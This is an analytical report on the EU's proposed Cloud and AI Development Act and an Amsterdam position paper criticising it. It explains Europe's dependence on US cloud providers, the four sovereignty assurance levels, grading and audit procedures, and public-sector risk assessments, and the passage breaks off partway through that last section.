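# The University of Amsterdam critique of the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

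## Europe's dependence on American cloud providers and the proposed law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026 to make Europe less dependent on foreign cloud companies and to get more data centres built. In November 2026, five researchers at the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law (IViR) argued in a position paper that the law would do too little about this dependence. The paper, by Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Kristina Irion, Anushka Mittal, Laurens Naudts and Charis Papaevangelou, is subtitled *Not the Industrial Policy the EU Needs*. According to the university's summary, *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), the researchers assessed five areas: the programme for cloud and AI leadership, the expansion of data centre capacity, public procurement, the four "Union assurance levels"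 the law would use to grade cloud services, and open source software together with the sharing of clouds between public bodies.

The researchers agree with the Commission that the dependence is a serious problem, but they disagree about the remedy. Digital autonomy is the ability to run and control digital services without depending on decisions taken outside the EU. The researchers think more data centres would do little to increase it, because foreign companies could build and fill many of them. They also think the purchasing rules could backfire. The law would limit the extra requirements that public authorities can set for many services, and Irion warns that it could "even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative".

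Ten days before the university announced the position paper, Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future and Kristina Irion (2026) published *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* examined only the part of CADA that deals with autonomy, and concluded that it was more likely to preserve the status quo than to change it. The two texts reach similar conclusions, but Irion co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent authors would be.

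### What a cloud service is, and why AI needs one

A customer of a cloud service uses computing power, storage or software on a provider's machines, over a network and on demand, and so avoids buying and running machines of its own. In the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing on the proposal, Tristan Marcelin follows the EU's cybersecurity agency in sorting these services into three types:

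- **Infrastructure:** the customer rents raw processing, storage or networking, for example a virtual computer on which it installs its own operating system.
- **Platform:** the customer gets ready-made tools with which to build and run its own applications.
- **Application:** the customer gets a finished program, such as office software or videoconferencing.

A town hall buys infrastructure when it runs its own tax program on rented virtual computers, and an application when its staff write letters in an online office suite. Leaving a provider tends to get harder as one moves from infrastructure towards applications, because virtual computers are fairly interchangeable, while an application built with one company's tools may need rewriting before it runs elsewhere. The three largest American providers sell all of these layers together, and Open Future's *Cloud infrastructure as a foundation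 for digital sovereignty* (2026) describes their offerings as tightly integrated bundles.

AI adds to the demand because large models need a great deal of computing. Training the kind of model behind a chatbot takes high-performance machines, which a cloud provider can supply. Running the finished model takes less computing. A small model will run on an ordinary computer, but a large one still needs powerful servers. A company could buy those servers, but Marcelin argues that it would then have to pay to buy and maintain them, and would lose the freedom to scale up and down.

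CADA's definition of a cloud computing service includes remote, on-demand access to AI systems. Only the delivery of the AI system counts as part of the service, not the system itself or its underlying model. If a ministry used an American model on a European provider's servers, the definition would therefore cover the cloud service but not the model.

### The market in numbers

Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the main "hyperscalers", the industry's word for the largest cloud companies. They hold over 70% of the European cloud market according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and "around 70%" according to the accompanying study of costs and effects, the Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). The largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, have 2% each. EU providers' combined share fell from 29% in 2017 to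 15% in 2022 and has not changed since. No European company was in Europe's top six in a ranking for the second quarter of 2024, which listed Amazon, Microsoft and Google first, followed by Oracle, Salesforce and IBM.

Many organisations repeat these shares, but most of their figures seem to come from one market research firm, Synergy Research Group. The Commission credits Synergy for the ranking. A note for the European Parliament (2025) cites it for the market shares, and the French think tank Institut de l'Entreprise (2026) takes its figure of 15% for 2025 from the same firm. The citations are therefore not separate confirmations, though the numbers may still be correct. The ranking also covers only infrastructure, platforms and privately hosted clouds. European companies do better in some kinds of application software. SAP had almost half of the specialised market for travel and expense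 software in 2023. But these exceptions are narrow, and Gineikyte-Kanclere, Eggert and Skiotyte (2025), in *European Software and Cyber Dependencies*, a study for the Parliament's industry committee, found American firms dominant in every major layer of software.

European cloud providers have grown even though their market share fell from 29% to 15%. According to the Institut de l'Entreprise, the European market reached €61 billion in 2024, six times its size in 2017, so half the share now represents roughly three times the revenue. European providers lost share because American providers grew faster. CADA could therefore bring European providers many new customers without increasing their market share.

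Reliance on American cloud providers is also common outside Europe. In mid-2024, Amazon had 32% of the worldwide market, Microsoft 23% and Google 12%, about two thirds in total. China is the large exception, where the law bars foreign-invested companies from offering data centre services without a local partner.

The Commission's staff first attribute the three companies' lead to contracts from the American government. In 2013 the Central Intelligence Agency gave Amazon a cloud contract worth $600 million, and later contracts from the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense were worth about $10 billion and $9 billion respectively. These contracts gave the providers steady revenue and pushed them to build secure services, which they then brought to Europe when demand there was just emerging.

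Higher capital spending explains much of the rest of the American providers' lead. Google spent $9.6 billion on data centres in the third quarter of 2025 alone. OVHcloud, a French company and one of the better-known European providers, had capital expenditure of €361.4 million in its whole 2025 financial year. It offers about 80 services, compared with roughly 200 at Amazon. The Commission's staff maintain that the European services are of equal quality, and that customers choose the hyperscalers for their breadth and the convenience of using one supplier for everything.

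Customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider because they face charges for moving their data out, proprietary formats and long contracts. Their staff have often trained on one provider's tools, and Amazon reports that over a million people are certified on its products.

CADA's purchasing rules look like an attempt to make European governments anchor customers, as American agencies were when the cloud industry was young. But the American agencies placed their orders before any rival had locked in customers, and European authorities would be placing theirs more than a decade later.

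### What the €264 billion counts

Besides the market share, the university's summary also says that the EU "spends €264 billion a year on predominantly US IT products and services". The figure comes from *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study by the French economics consultancy Asterès for Cigref, an association of large French companies that buy digital technology. Attributing the spending to "the EU" makes it sound like public money, but Asterès set out to estimate what European companies pay American suppliers for cloud services and software.

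French parliamentary hearings have since helped clarify the number. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), the record of a hearing with Cigref's head on 30 April 2026, the committee's chairman describes the finding as 83% of European companies' purchases of cloud and software, or about €265 billion a year. At another hearing there, a speaker put the purchases at $285 billion and said that 80% of the value added arises in the United States. The Commission's staff conflate what Europeans spend with what the US economy gains when they write that the purchases add €264 billion to it. On the speaker's percentage, the American part would be nearer €210 billion.

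There is a further catch for a debate about cloud law. Only about a third of the money concerns cloud, according to testimony at yet another Assemblée nationale hearing. That would be some €88 billion, with the remainder going on other software. And €264 billion is more than four times the entire €61 billion market in which the hyperscalers hold their 70%, so the two headline numbers cannot describe the same thing. (Even the cloud third is larger than €61 billion, presumably because Asterès includes online applications that Synergy leaves out.)

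The estimate is useful only for its order of magnitude, because Asterès itself called for more reliable trade data and its client represents buyers who would like better terms. The same caution applies to a follow-up study, CIO Platform Nederland's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026), which reports that costs rose by 8.7% a year over three years, with jumps of up to 51% at contract renewal. These figures come from a survey of 54 chief information officers, which is decent evidence that large customers feel squeezed but shows rather little about European prices in general.

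### Access to data by US authorities

Competition law ordinarily deals with high prices and market dominance. The Commission argues for stronger measures because the dominant companies are under US jurisdiction. Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, highlights two legal risks from the Commission's memorandum: US authorities could obtain European data, and US sanctions could cut off European users.

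Two American laws let US authorities obtain data held by cloud providers. In criminal proceedings, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act lets law enforcement demand electronic data from any provider within the reach of US courts, wherever the data is stored. The authorities need valid legal process, which for the content of communications means a warrant based on probable cause. For intelligence purposes, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) permits surveillance of foreigners outside the United States and allows the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to compel American communication providers to help. Neither procedure requires a European court or authority to take part. Storing the data in Frankfurt or Paris does not prevent this, because access depends on who controls the provider.

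The best-known illustration is the testimony a Microsoft representative gave under oath to the French Senate in 2025. The representative could not guarantee that the company would never pass French data to US authorities without French approval, but said this had not yet happened. The testimony confirms that the legal exposure is real, even though Microsoft had good reason to deny it.

In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, an analysis of CADA, the law firm CMS calls the attention to the CLOUD Act understandable but the legal position more nuanced than a divide between EU and non-EU companies. The Commission's description of the CLOUD Act supports that view, since US courts can reach both companies established in the United States and foreign companies with a sufficient presence there. A European provider with a large American business might therefore face the same demands as an American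 one, while a provider that operates only in Europe would not. The location of a company's headquarters is a good first indication of its exposure, but not a conclusive one. It is a better indication for section 702, because the Commission describes the directives as binding on US providers.

### Interruption of service

On 6 February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court in The Hague, through Executive Order 14203, in response to the court's investigations into the war in Gaza. Such sanctions require companies under US jurisdiction to stop dealing with the people sanctioned. According to the Commission, the court's sanctioned chief prosecutor then lost access to a service.

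Accounts differ on how far the interruption went. Sogeti's consultancy report *Access Denied* (2026) describes restricted access to the digital services that the court used, without an outage or a cyberattack. The Commission mentions only the prosecutor. Microsoft, which supplied the court's e-mail, has publicly denied that it ever stopped serving the court. The Commission's and Microsoft's statements are compatible, since one official can lose an account while the court keeps its contract. The episode shows how a US government order can cut off a person in The Hague from a working service, which is what worries the Commission. Citing it as proof that Washington switched off an international court overstates what happened.

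Europe can also acquire this exposure without any public body choosing an American supplier. The Commission's other example is Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that the American company Kyndryl planned to take over. Solvinity runs part of the system that 16.5 million Dutch citizens use to prove their identity to the tax administration and other departments. The Dutch administration had bought from a Dutch company, but the takeover would have put that company under American control. The Commission estimates that a foreign measure affecting Kyndryl's services could then disrupt life for 90% of the Dutch population. No such disruption has happened, but the possibility explains why a law on this subject has to consider who owns and controls a supplier over time, as well as which company signed the contract.

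The Commission's staff also list harms from dependence that have little to do with the providers being American. Outages at Amazon have taken down many services at once. After Broadcom, an American chip and software company, bought the software maker VMware, users reported price increases of 800% to 1,500%. A European provider with 70% of the market could cause the same problems. Buying from several suppliers helps against outages and price rises, but protection from foreign orders requires suppliers that a foreign government cannot command, which are much harder to find.

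American providers have responded to these worries with "sovereign cloud" products, which promise European customers more control. *From Common Worries to Digital Commons* (2026), a report from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, concludes that these products do not resolve the core concerns about confidentiality and continuity. One of the main questions CADA would settle is whether the EU should accept these products, and for which public services.

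### Where CADA comes from and what is in it

The idea of such a law comes from Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, who recommended it in a September 2024 report on European competitiveness. His case was mostly about growth. He argued that Europe needed computing power and AI for its digital transformation, and needed to keep a foothold in areas where sovereignty mattered, such as security and encryption. The European Commission (2026) still justifies the law with the report's figure for the investment gap in infrastructure, about €75 billion until 2030.

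The Commission consulted the public between April and July 2025 and received 436 responses. In December 2025 the Council, where the governments of the Member States meet, asked for common criteria for sovereign cloud services. The proposal, one of four in a package on technological sovereignty, combined Draghi's growth agenda with the newer worry about foreign control. Much of the Amsterdam criticism is that the proposal gives growth priority over that worry.

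CADA has 48 articles in five titles:

| Title | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1–2 | Subject matter and definitions |
| II | 3–9 | Research and deployment programmes for cloud and AI; a national cloud and AI strategy from every Member State within a year; computing resources for priority projects in frontier AI |
| III | 10–15 | Zones with faster permits for data centres; strategic data centre projects; monitoring of the gap between capacity and demand |
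| IV | 16–44 | Four assurance levels for cloud services; risk assessments of public activities; rules for public buyers; the sharing of capacity between public bodies; joint purchasing; open source software |
| V | 45–48 | The Commission's powers to add detailed rules; a review; dates of application |

Title IV contains 29 of the 48 articles and covers three of the researchers' five areas. Titles II and III cover the other two. Title III includes the Commission's aim of tripling Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

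The proposal has two legal bases in the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The research and deployment programmes are based on Article 173(3), which lets the EU support the competitiveness of industry but not harmonise national laws. The rules on data centres and cloud services are based on Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the internal market works.

To base CADA on Article 114, the Commission has to present the differences between national rules as a problem for the market. It names inconsistent sovereignty criteria and varying procurement practices as obstacles for providers who want to work across borders. Yet some of those differences exist because certain countries have moved further than others. France already requires certified providers for sensitive data, and the Dutch parliament has called on its government to rely less on American clouds.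 A common rule can raise standards in hesitant countries, but it can also stop ambitious ones from going beyond it, which Irion fears for the Netherlands in particular. CADA's effect would depend on how much room its articles leave for stricter national choices.

CADA is still a proposal and must pass through the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, in which the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on the same text. As a regulation, it would apply directly in every Member State without being transposed into national law. The Dutch government (2026) notes in its assessment that the Council would decide by qualified majority, so no single country could veto the law, and a government that wants stricter rules than the Commission proposed would need support from other governments.

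## Grading cloud services on four assurance levels

Under CADA, American providers' future business with European governments would depend largely on a grading system. The law would sort cloud services into four Union assurance levels, from 1 (the lowest) to 4, by how well they protect customers from control by countries outside the EU. With a few exceptions, public bodies could buy only graded services. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026), a provider would not need a grade to operate in the EU, but having one could matter commercially if it wanted public customers.

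### What each level requires

Annex II of the European Commission's proposal contains seven criteria for level 1 and eleven for each higher level. A service must meet every criterion for its own level and any lower levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ownership and control** | Provider has its seat in the EU; foreign owners may control it | Provider and subcontractors have their seats in the EU; foreign owners may control them if safeguards stop interference | No control from a third country, unless the Commission has admitted that country | No control from a third country, without exception |
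| **Data location** | EU, unless the customer requires otherwise | As level 1 | As level 1 | Sensitive data stay in the EU without exception |
| **Foreign legal access** | No general criterion | Foreign-controlled providers must prevent access; European ones must wall off subsidiaries abroad | As level 2 for providers from admitted countries; same rule on subsidiaries | Ownership rule, plus the rule on subsidiaries |
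| **Continuity** | No general criterion | Foreign-controlled providers must prevent disruption and must not have to apply foreign sanctions | As level 2 for providers from admitted countries | Ownership rule |
| **Staff** | Support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | Staff and support in the EU; EU citizens available if the customer needs them | EU citizens, with security clearance where appropriate | As level 3 |
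| **Software** | No general criterion | Full list of components; protection against remote tampering; code audits and a migration plan for foreign software | As level 2 | No effective foreign control over the software's development or maintenance |
| **Cybersecurity** | State-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" certificate | "Substantial" certificate | "High" certificate |

Level 1 mostly concerns location. It has no general criterion on foreign access to data or interruption of service, the two dangers the Commission uses to justify the law. The Commission nevertheless defends a compulsory level 1 in recital 64 by saying it would reduce both. It might reduce them slightly, but US authorities can demand data from a provider under their jurisdiction wherever the provider stores it.

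Level 1 has only one rule on foreign law. A foreign-controlled provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. This rule looks aimed at China, which since 2021 has required companies to report new vulnerabilities to the government within 48 hours. It would have little effect on American providers.

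The requirements from level 2 up depend heavily on the meaning of "control". CADA takes its definition from the European Defence Fund regulation, where control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies. A majority shareholding is the clearest case, but auditors would also look for vetoes, rights to appoint directors, and loans or long supply contracts that give an outsider similar power. According to ComplexDiscovery, they would trace all shareholders up to the ultimate owners. The audit evidence listed in Annex III includes details of anyone with at least 5% of the capital or votes. This threshold only triggers disclosure, so an American fund with 6% of a European provider would be disclosed but would not control the company for that reason alone.

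*EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans*, a law firm article on Mondaq, argues that a provider's chances depend less on its engineering than on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction. CMS similarly sees a shift from how services operate to who controls them. Both descriptions fit the step from level 2 to level 3 well, but they fit level 4 less well, since a wholly European company could fail to reach that level because of its software.

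At level 4, a provider would have to show that no third country, and no company based in one, has effective control over the design, development, maintenance or evolution of its software components. The ability to materially influence maintenance priorities or security fixes would count as effective control. A European provider that built its cloud on VMware, which the American company Broadcom now owns, would therefore fail. Open source software is harder to classify, because American foundations oversee Linux and Kubernetes, on which much of the cloud industry runs, but anyone may copy the code and develop it independently. Annex II does not specify whether a foundation's influence amounts to control. If auditors decided that it did, very few services would reach level 4.

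### The missing cybersecurity certificate

The certificates in the last row of the table would come from a European scheme for cloud services, usually called EUCS, that does not exist yet. The EU's cybersecurity agency began work on it after the Commission requested it in 2019. Governments then argued for years about whether its top grade should exclude providers that must obey foreign laws. France was the best-known supporter of exclusion.

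In the financial statement attached to CADA, the European Commission concludes that cybersecurity and sovereignty need separate treatment. A service can be very secure against hackers even if a foreign court can give its owner orders. Under CADA, EUCS would cover security and the assurance levels would cover control, which might make EUCS easier to finish.

Until EUCS exists, national schemes would take its place. Where a country has none, Annex II applies the highest cybersecurity standards under EU law, with the same wording for levels 2, 3 and 4, so the criteria would no longer distinguish "substantial" from "high". Annex III partly fixes this by letting auditors accept certificates under a 2024 European technical specification, which has its own grades. But the interim rules would still vary between countries, and the Commission proposed common levels to end such variation.

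### How a provider would get its grade

For level 1, a provider checks for itself whether it meets the criteria. It then publishes a statement that it does, takes responsibility for that statement and sends it with the evidence to a national authority. If the provider is a small or medium-sized company, its statement takes effect automatically throughout the EU, without the authority's check.

For levels 2 to 4, a provider chooses and pays an independent auditor. This gives the auditor a reason to favour the provider, so Article 20 prohibits fees that depend on the result. The auditor also may not sell the provider other services related to the audited matters during the year before the audit or the year after it.

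Another condition bars anyone who audited the provider under CADA in the previous ten years. This is stricter than the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets auditors of large online platforms serve for up to ten consecutive years. Read literally, CADA would let an auditor do only one full audit per client every ten years, although the same auditor could do the compulsory annual reviews. This may be a drafting error, but if it is not, the EU would need many auditors who understand cloud services.

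The decision on the grade belongs to the authority of the country where the provider has its main establishment. Under Article 17 of the European Commission's proposal, the steps are as follows:

1. The authority has 60 days to assess the evidence. It can reject the application, request more information or draft a decision in the provider's favour.
2. The authorities of the other Member States have 60 days to comment on a favourable draft.
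3. If nobody objects, the authority adopts the decision and the grade holds in every Member State.
4. If an authority objects and the first one insists, the objecting authority can refer the case to the Commission, whose decision is binding.

A smooth application would thus take up to four months after the audit. The service then enters a public central register.

Providers must report any material change that may affect their grade. If Solvinity, the Dutch company that helps run the national login system, had held level 3 under CADA, its planned takeover by the American company Kyndryl would have been such a change. The auditor and the authority would have had to reconsider the grade, and Solvinity would presumably have lost it, unless the Commission had by then admitted the United States to level 3. The register would have shown the revocation for five years. But Articles 16 to 28 contain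 no rule on what happens to contracts that public bodies, such as the Dutch administration, have already signed.

Each Member State would set its own penalties. CADA would require them to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and lists factors to consider, including the provider's turnover in the EU. It sets no minimum or maximum penalty, whereas EU data protection law caps fines at 4% of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. Customers could also claim compensation from a provider for damage caused by an infringement.

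The system is stricter before recognition than after it. Before recognition, any national authority can take its objection to the Commission and obtain a binding decision. Afterwards, an authority that suspects a provider of breaking the rules can only request an investigation by the authority in the country where the provider has its main establishment, which has two months to respond. The Commission can make the same request, but Article 28 does not let it impose an outcome. Enforcement would therefore depend heavily on that country's authority. Microsoft and Google, for example, run their European businesses from Ireland.

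### Could an American provider reach level 2?

The Amsterdam researchers argue that American providers could meet much of levels 1 and 2. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion also find that level 2 allows "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the hyperscalers.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026, is a good test. Amazon's German subsidiaries run it with staff who live in the EU. Amazon stores customer data and account information there, keeps the service separate from its other clouds, and says the service could keep running without a connection to them.

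Amazon would have no real difficulty meeting Level 1. The operating companies and data centres are in the EU, and American law has no general duty to report unexploited software flaws to the government. Amazon could certify this itself, subject to the authority's check.

Amazon's offer also fits many of the level 2 criteria. Its staff and support are in the EU, and Amazon could promise by contract not to train foreign AI systems on data from the service. The criteria on software and foreign control are much harder to meet.

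A level 2 provider that uses software owned by a third-country company needs a documented plan for migrating if the vendor fails or a foreign government imposes restrictions. It must also open the security-relevant parts of the code to audit. A European provider could write such a plan for one foreign component among many. Amazon's service consists largely of its own software, so its plan would have to explain how the service would continue without Amazon. Where no equivalent exists, Annex III requires only a fallback with "minimal viable functionality".

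The criterion on foreign control would probably decide the matter. A foreign-controlled provider must show that it has taken the legal, technical and organisational measures needed to ensure that access by a third country to customer data "is prevented". The same goes for disruption of the service. There are two ways to read this:

- **Strict reading:** an Amazon subsidiary cannot prevent access, because a US court can order the parent to hand over what its subsidiary holds. Annex III supports this reading. Auditors should look for proof that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a foreign request, even one for encrypted data. If only the customer held the keys, Amazon could not read the stored data, but it could still hand over the encrypted files.
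- **Lenient reading:** strong safeguards are enough, such as European directors with a duty to refuse, and systems that American staff cannot enter. Annex II supports this reading, because its detailed conditions for foreign-controlled providers would be rather pointless if none could ever pass. Annex III also describes itself as only indicative.

Under Annex III, auditors also request proof that the Commission has admitted the provider's home country, and this is not limited to level 3. Taken literally, that would close level 2 to American companies as well. It is probably a drafting error, since Annex II contains no such condition for level 2, but a rival challenging Amazon's grade in court would surely use it.

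Recital 48 of the European Commission's proposal counts against the lenient reading of level 2. The Commission states there that providers' tailored versions of their services do not address the core sovereignty issues, because foreign laws still apply to them and disruption remains possible. If so, Amazon's offer should fail level 2. If auditors passed it anyway, public bodies would be relying for important tasks on a service that, by the Commission's own account, does not protect them. The Commission could answer that the recital describes today's products and that level 2 would push providers to build better ones. This is plausible for technical barriers but less plausible for the legal problem, because the subsidiary would have the same owner however well the service was engineered.

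The researchers' claim therefore holds for level 1 and for many criteria at level 2. The criteria in doubt are the most important ones, and the proposal leaves them to auditors and authorities.

CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry association whose members include Amazon and Google, has the opposite complaint. It calls CADA's standards "unrealistic" and fears that national governments would use them to shut out trusted foreign vendors. Lawfare also describes the proposal as aimed squarely at American cloud companies' position. These views conflict less with Irion's than they seem to, because levels 3 and 4 would exclude American-controlled providers as the law stands, while Warso and Irion worry more about level 1, where most public activities would fall, and level 2.

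### European companies with American suppliers

American services might also reach the higher levels through European intermediaries. CISPE, the trade association of European cloud providers, warns in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy* that a European reseller could "launder" a foreign-controlled service into one graded at level 2, 3 or 4.

Suppose a French company has a ministry contract and meets all the criteria itself, but rents its servers from an American-owned firm. At levels 3 and 4, Annex II counts a supplier as a subcontractor only if it contracts directly with the provider and may need access to classified or sensitive information. If the American-owned firm needs no such access, its ownership would not count under the level 3 rule.

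CISPE's members compete with the hyperscalers and would gain from a stricter rule, but its reading of the definition is sound. The loophole is somewhat smaller than CISPE suggests, because a level 3 service must also meet the level 2 criteria, and the level 2 definition covers every direct subcontractor that contributes to the service. The American-owned firm would therefore still need the level 2 safeguards, though the ministry's service would be labelled level 3 while running on machines with only that protection. A supplier further down the chain, with no direct contract with the provider, would fall outside the definition at every level.

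Licensing is a more open route. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud technology in France. Such a company could satisfy the ownership rule at level 3, which allows foreign software with code audits and a migration plan. It would not qualify for level 4 because of that level's software rule. A note in Annex III confirms that joint ventures with foreign companies can qualify, though it is unclear at which level.

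Licensing protects against foreign access to data. If Google has no access to the machines, it cannot hand over the data on them or simply switch them off. But Google could stop supplying updates, and it would still receive part of the public money. Level 3 would therefore suit a government mainly concerned with confidentiality better than one that wants to build up a European industry.

### Admitting other countries to level 3

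The ban on foreign control at level 3 has an exception. Under Article 18, the Commission could name "associated third countries" whose companies may apply. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) points out that level 4 has no such exception. A country would have to meet six conditions:

- The Commission has formally found that it protects personal data adequately.
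- It has no powers over the provider that conflict with the EU's rules on foreign access to non-personal data.
- It has no measures that could force the provider to disrupt a service, or to apply sanctions that are not legitimate under EU or national law.
- It has no measures that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology.
- Its cloud market is open to EU providers.
- It gives EU providers equivalent access to its public contracts.

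Admission would only allow a company to apply. The company would then have to show that its owners and their government could not interfere with the service, much as at level 2. It would also need EU citizens as staff, so a British provider could not run a level 3 service with British employees.

Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* calls the conditions strict, and the United States does not appear to meet them. The EU's current finding on US data protection covers only companies that join a certification scheme, and the Commission must consider such limits under recital 61. The sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court are a clearer obstacle because they oblige US companies to cut off people in Europe.

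Warso and Irion object because the Commission would decide whether a country meets the conditions, and could do so after Parliament and the Council had adopted the law. The Commission also negotiates trade with the same governments, and could come under pressure to be generous. The EU's Court of Justice has already struck down two Commission decisions that found American data protection adequate, one in 2015 and the other in 2020. Courts can correct such political decisions, but this takes years, and public bodies might move sensitive work to the providers in question before then.

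A committee of national representatives would vote on each admission, so the Commission would not decide entirely alone. Article 18 would require only a published list of countries. Warso and Irion also want a public consultation and a published assessment of each condition. Their proposal would take little work and make a weak decision easier to challenge.

There is also a good case for openness, because excluding a provider that a country cannot interfere with reduces choice without making anyone safer. The last two conditions could also help European companies sell abroad. In *Cloud AI Development Act*, Bitkom, the German digital industry association, calls for openness to trusted partners "without diluting the framework". CMS similarly argues that Europe need not choose between sovereignty and openness.

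The conditions may be too strict even for close partners. The Commission considers data protection in Japan and the United Kingdom adequate, but both countries have sanctions laws that bind their companies. Whether each measure is "legitimate" under European law could be disputed case by case. The EU also has sanctions, so a foreign country that copied Article 18 might have to exclude European providers. CCIA Europe may mean this when it objects to standards "that the EU itself cannot meet". If no country could pass a literal test, the Commission would have to leave the exception unused or interpret it generously, and Warso and Irion fear a generous interpretation.

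### Hardware

Annex II covers software and explicitly excludes hardware. A level 4 provider would have to keep its servers in the EU, but every processor in them could be American. Warso and Irion consider this inconsistent because software and hardware dependencies are closely connected. They want the assessment to include critical components and supply chains.

The best defence of the omission is that a strict rule would leave almost nothing to buy. Annex I of the European Commission's proposal lists AI servers with chips designed and made in the EU among the things Europe still has to develop. The danger is also less immediate than with online services, which a foreign government can order a provider to suspend today, because servers already delivered would keep working after an export ban. The ban would hurt when the provider needed spare parts or wanted to expand, which could be quite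 soon for AI providers because they constantly buy new chips.

The assessment could include hardware without banning foreign chips. CADA already requires a list of software components from level 2 up, and a similar list for hardware would at least show public buyers where they are exposed. Some of the work would overlap with the audits under Annex III, in which auditors check how providers manage changes to firmware, the software built into hardware.

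### Training AI on customer data

From level 2 up, nobody may use data generated by using the service to train an AI system operated by a third country or a company established in one. Warso and Irion point out that this rule does not explicitly cover all customer data, such as the documents that a public body uploads, and does not expressly stop a provider from using customer data to train its own AI within the EU.

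The second gap is wider than it looks because the rule refers to where a company is established, not who controls it. On a literal reading, a hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary, which is established in the EU, could train an AI system on a ministry's usage data, provided it operated the system and the data stayed in the EU.

Annex III would close most of both gaps. It lists contract clauses that cover data "processed or generated" by using the service and that restrict all processing to delivering the service, which excludes improving the provider's models. But the annex's legal force is uncertain, because Article 21 requires auditors to assess compliance on the basis of the evidence in Annex III, while the annex is labelled indicative. A provider without these clauses could argue that it still met the actual criterion.

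Data protection law already restricts what a provider may do with personal data it handles for a customer, so the gap matters most for other material, such as technical plans or budget drafts. Warso and Irion propose to prohibit any training on customer data unless the public body explicitly authorises it. Much of the necessary wording is already in Annex III and could easily be moved into Annex II.

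### American AI models on European servers

The grades would provide little information about AI models, which recital 10 excludes from the definition of a cloud service. The consequences for a ministry that wants to use an American model hosted in Europe depend on who delivers the model.

If the American developer ran the model as an online service, it would be the cloud provider, and its ownership would keep the service from reaching level 3. If a European company ran the same model under licence, only that company's ownership would count, and the service might reach level 3 or 4. The US government could still order the developer to withdraw the licence or stop the updates. The migration plan that Annex II requires for foreign software might not help, because the model would be outside the service under assessment.

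An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, carries less risk. The ministry or its provider would have a copy that no foreign order could switch off, though the ministry might not get later versions.

According to Mondaq, a leading American AI model was abruptly suspended nine days after the Commission presented its package. A high grade for the underlying cloud service would not have protected a public body that relied on that model.

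There is still a reason to leave models out. Barczentewicz (2026), in *Build AI, Don't Block Access*, written shortly before the proposal, argued that the gap between the best AI systems and the alternatives was widening, and that Europe should not cut itself off from the best. If level 4 required a European model, the most sensitive public services might have to use weaker AI than everyone else. Requiring providers to keep a tested substitute ready would be less burdensome than a ban and would address the risk of sudden withdrawal. Under Annex III, providers are already expected to have substitutes for ordinary software, so the omission of models looks more like an oversight than a deliberate compromise.

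### Who would keep the grades consistent

Under CADA, 27 countries would grade services, and the Commission would be responsible for ensuring that each level means the same in all of them. It would settle disputes between national authorities over recognition, name the associated third countries and set detailed rules for audits. It would also review the criteria at least every 18 months and could amend them through delegated acts, which take effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, normally two months. The requirements for each level could therefore change considerably without a new law.

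Warso and Irion think this concentrates too much power in a political institution exposed to geopolitical pressure. They propose an independent board of national authorities instead. Data protection already has such a board, the European Data Protection Board, which can issue binding decisions when national authorities disagree. The argument is strongest for disputes over individual providers. The decision on whether a particular American-owned service meets level 2 should rest on evidence, but the Commission might have to make it during a trade negotiation. Unlike the admission of a third country, this decision would not go to the committee of national representatives under Article 17.

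In the Commission's favour, someone has to be able to overrule a lenient national authority, and a board of these authorities might hesitate to overrule one of its own members. Changing the criteria is also a political choice, for which the Commission answers to Parliament.

A board's independence would also depend on the authorities that sit on it. Article 25 would require them to act impartially, but only recital 59, which is not binding, mentions independence. A Member State could therefore appoint a ministry as its authority, even one that was trying to persuade Amazon or Microsoft to build a data centre there.

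## Deciding which public services need which level

Under Article 29 of the European Commission's proposal, national governments would use a "sovereignty risk assessment" to decide which public services need which of the four grades. EU institutions would do the same for their own activities. These assessments would largely determine how much of the public market stays open to American-controlled providers.

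### The assessment step by step

A government would proceed as follows:

1. It lists the public activities that use cloud services, or will use them, and that "contribute to the preservation of public order". It looks for them in the sectors that NIS2 covers (the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services) and in national security, internal security, external border management, defence, justice and law enforcement.
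2. It assigns each activity on the list to level 2, 3 or 4.
3. Within three months, it sends the results to the Commission and indicates where it departed from the Commission's methodology.
4. If the Commission finds a level inappropriate, it may specify a different one.
5. If an activity then needs another cloud service, the public body has at most 12 months to move.

Whatever a government leaves off the list falls to level 1 under Article 30.

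The first assessment would be due one year after CADA enters into force, around early 2029 on the Commission's timetable. Governments would repeat it every two years, or sooner if necessary. This would require about twice as many assessments as the four-year cycle that the Commission's staff describe in the impact assessment.

Governments would have to consider at least three things under paragraph 2:

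- **The data:** how sensitive, critical and extensive they are, and what risks the processing of personal data creates for the people concerned.
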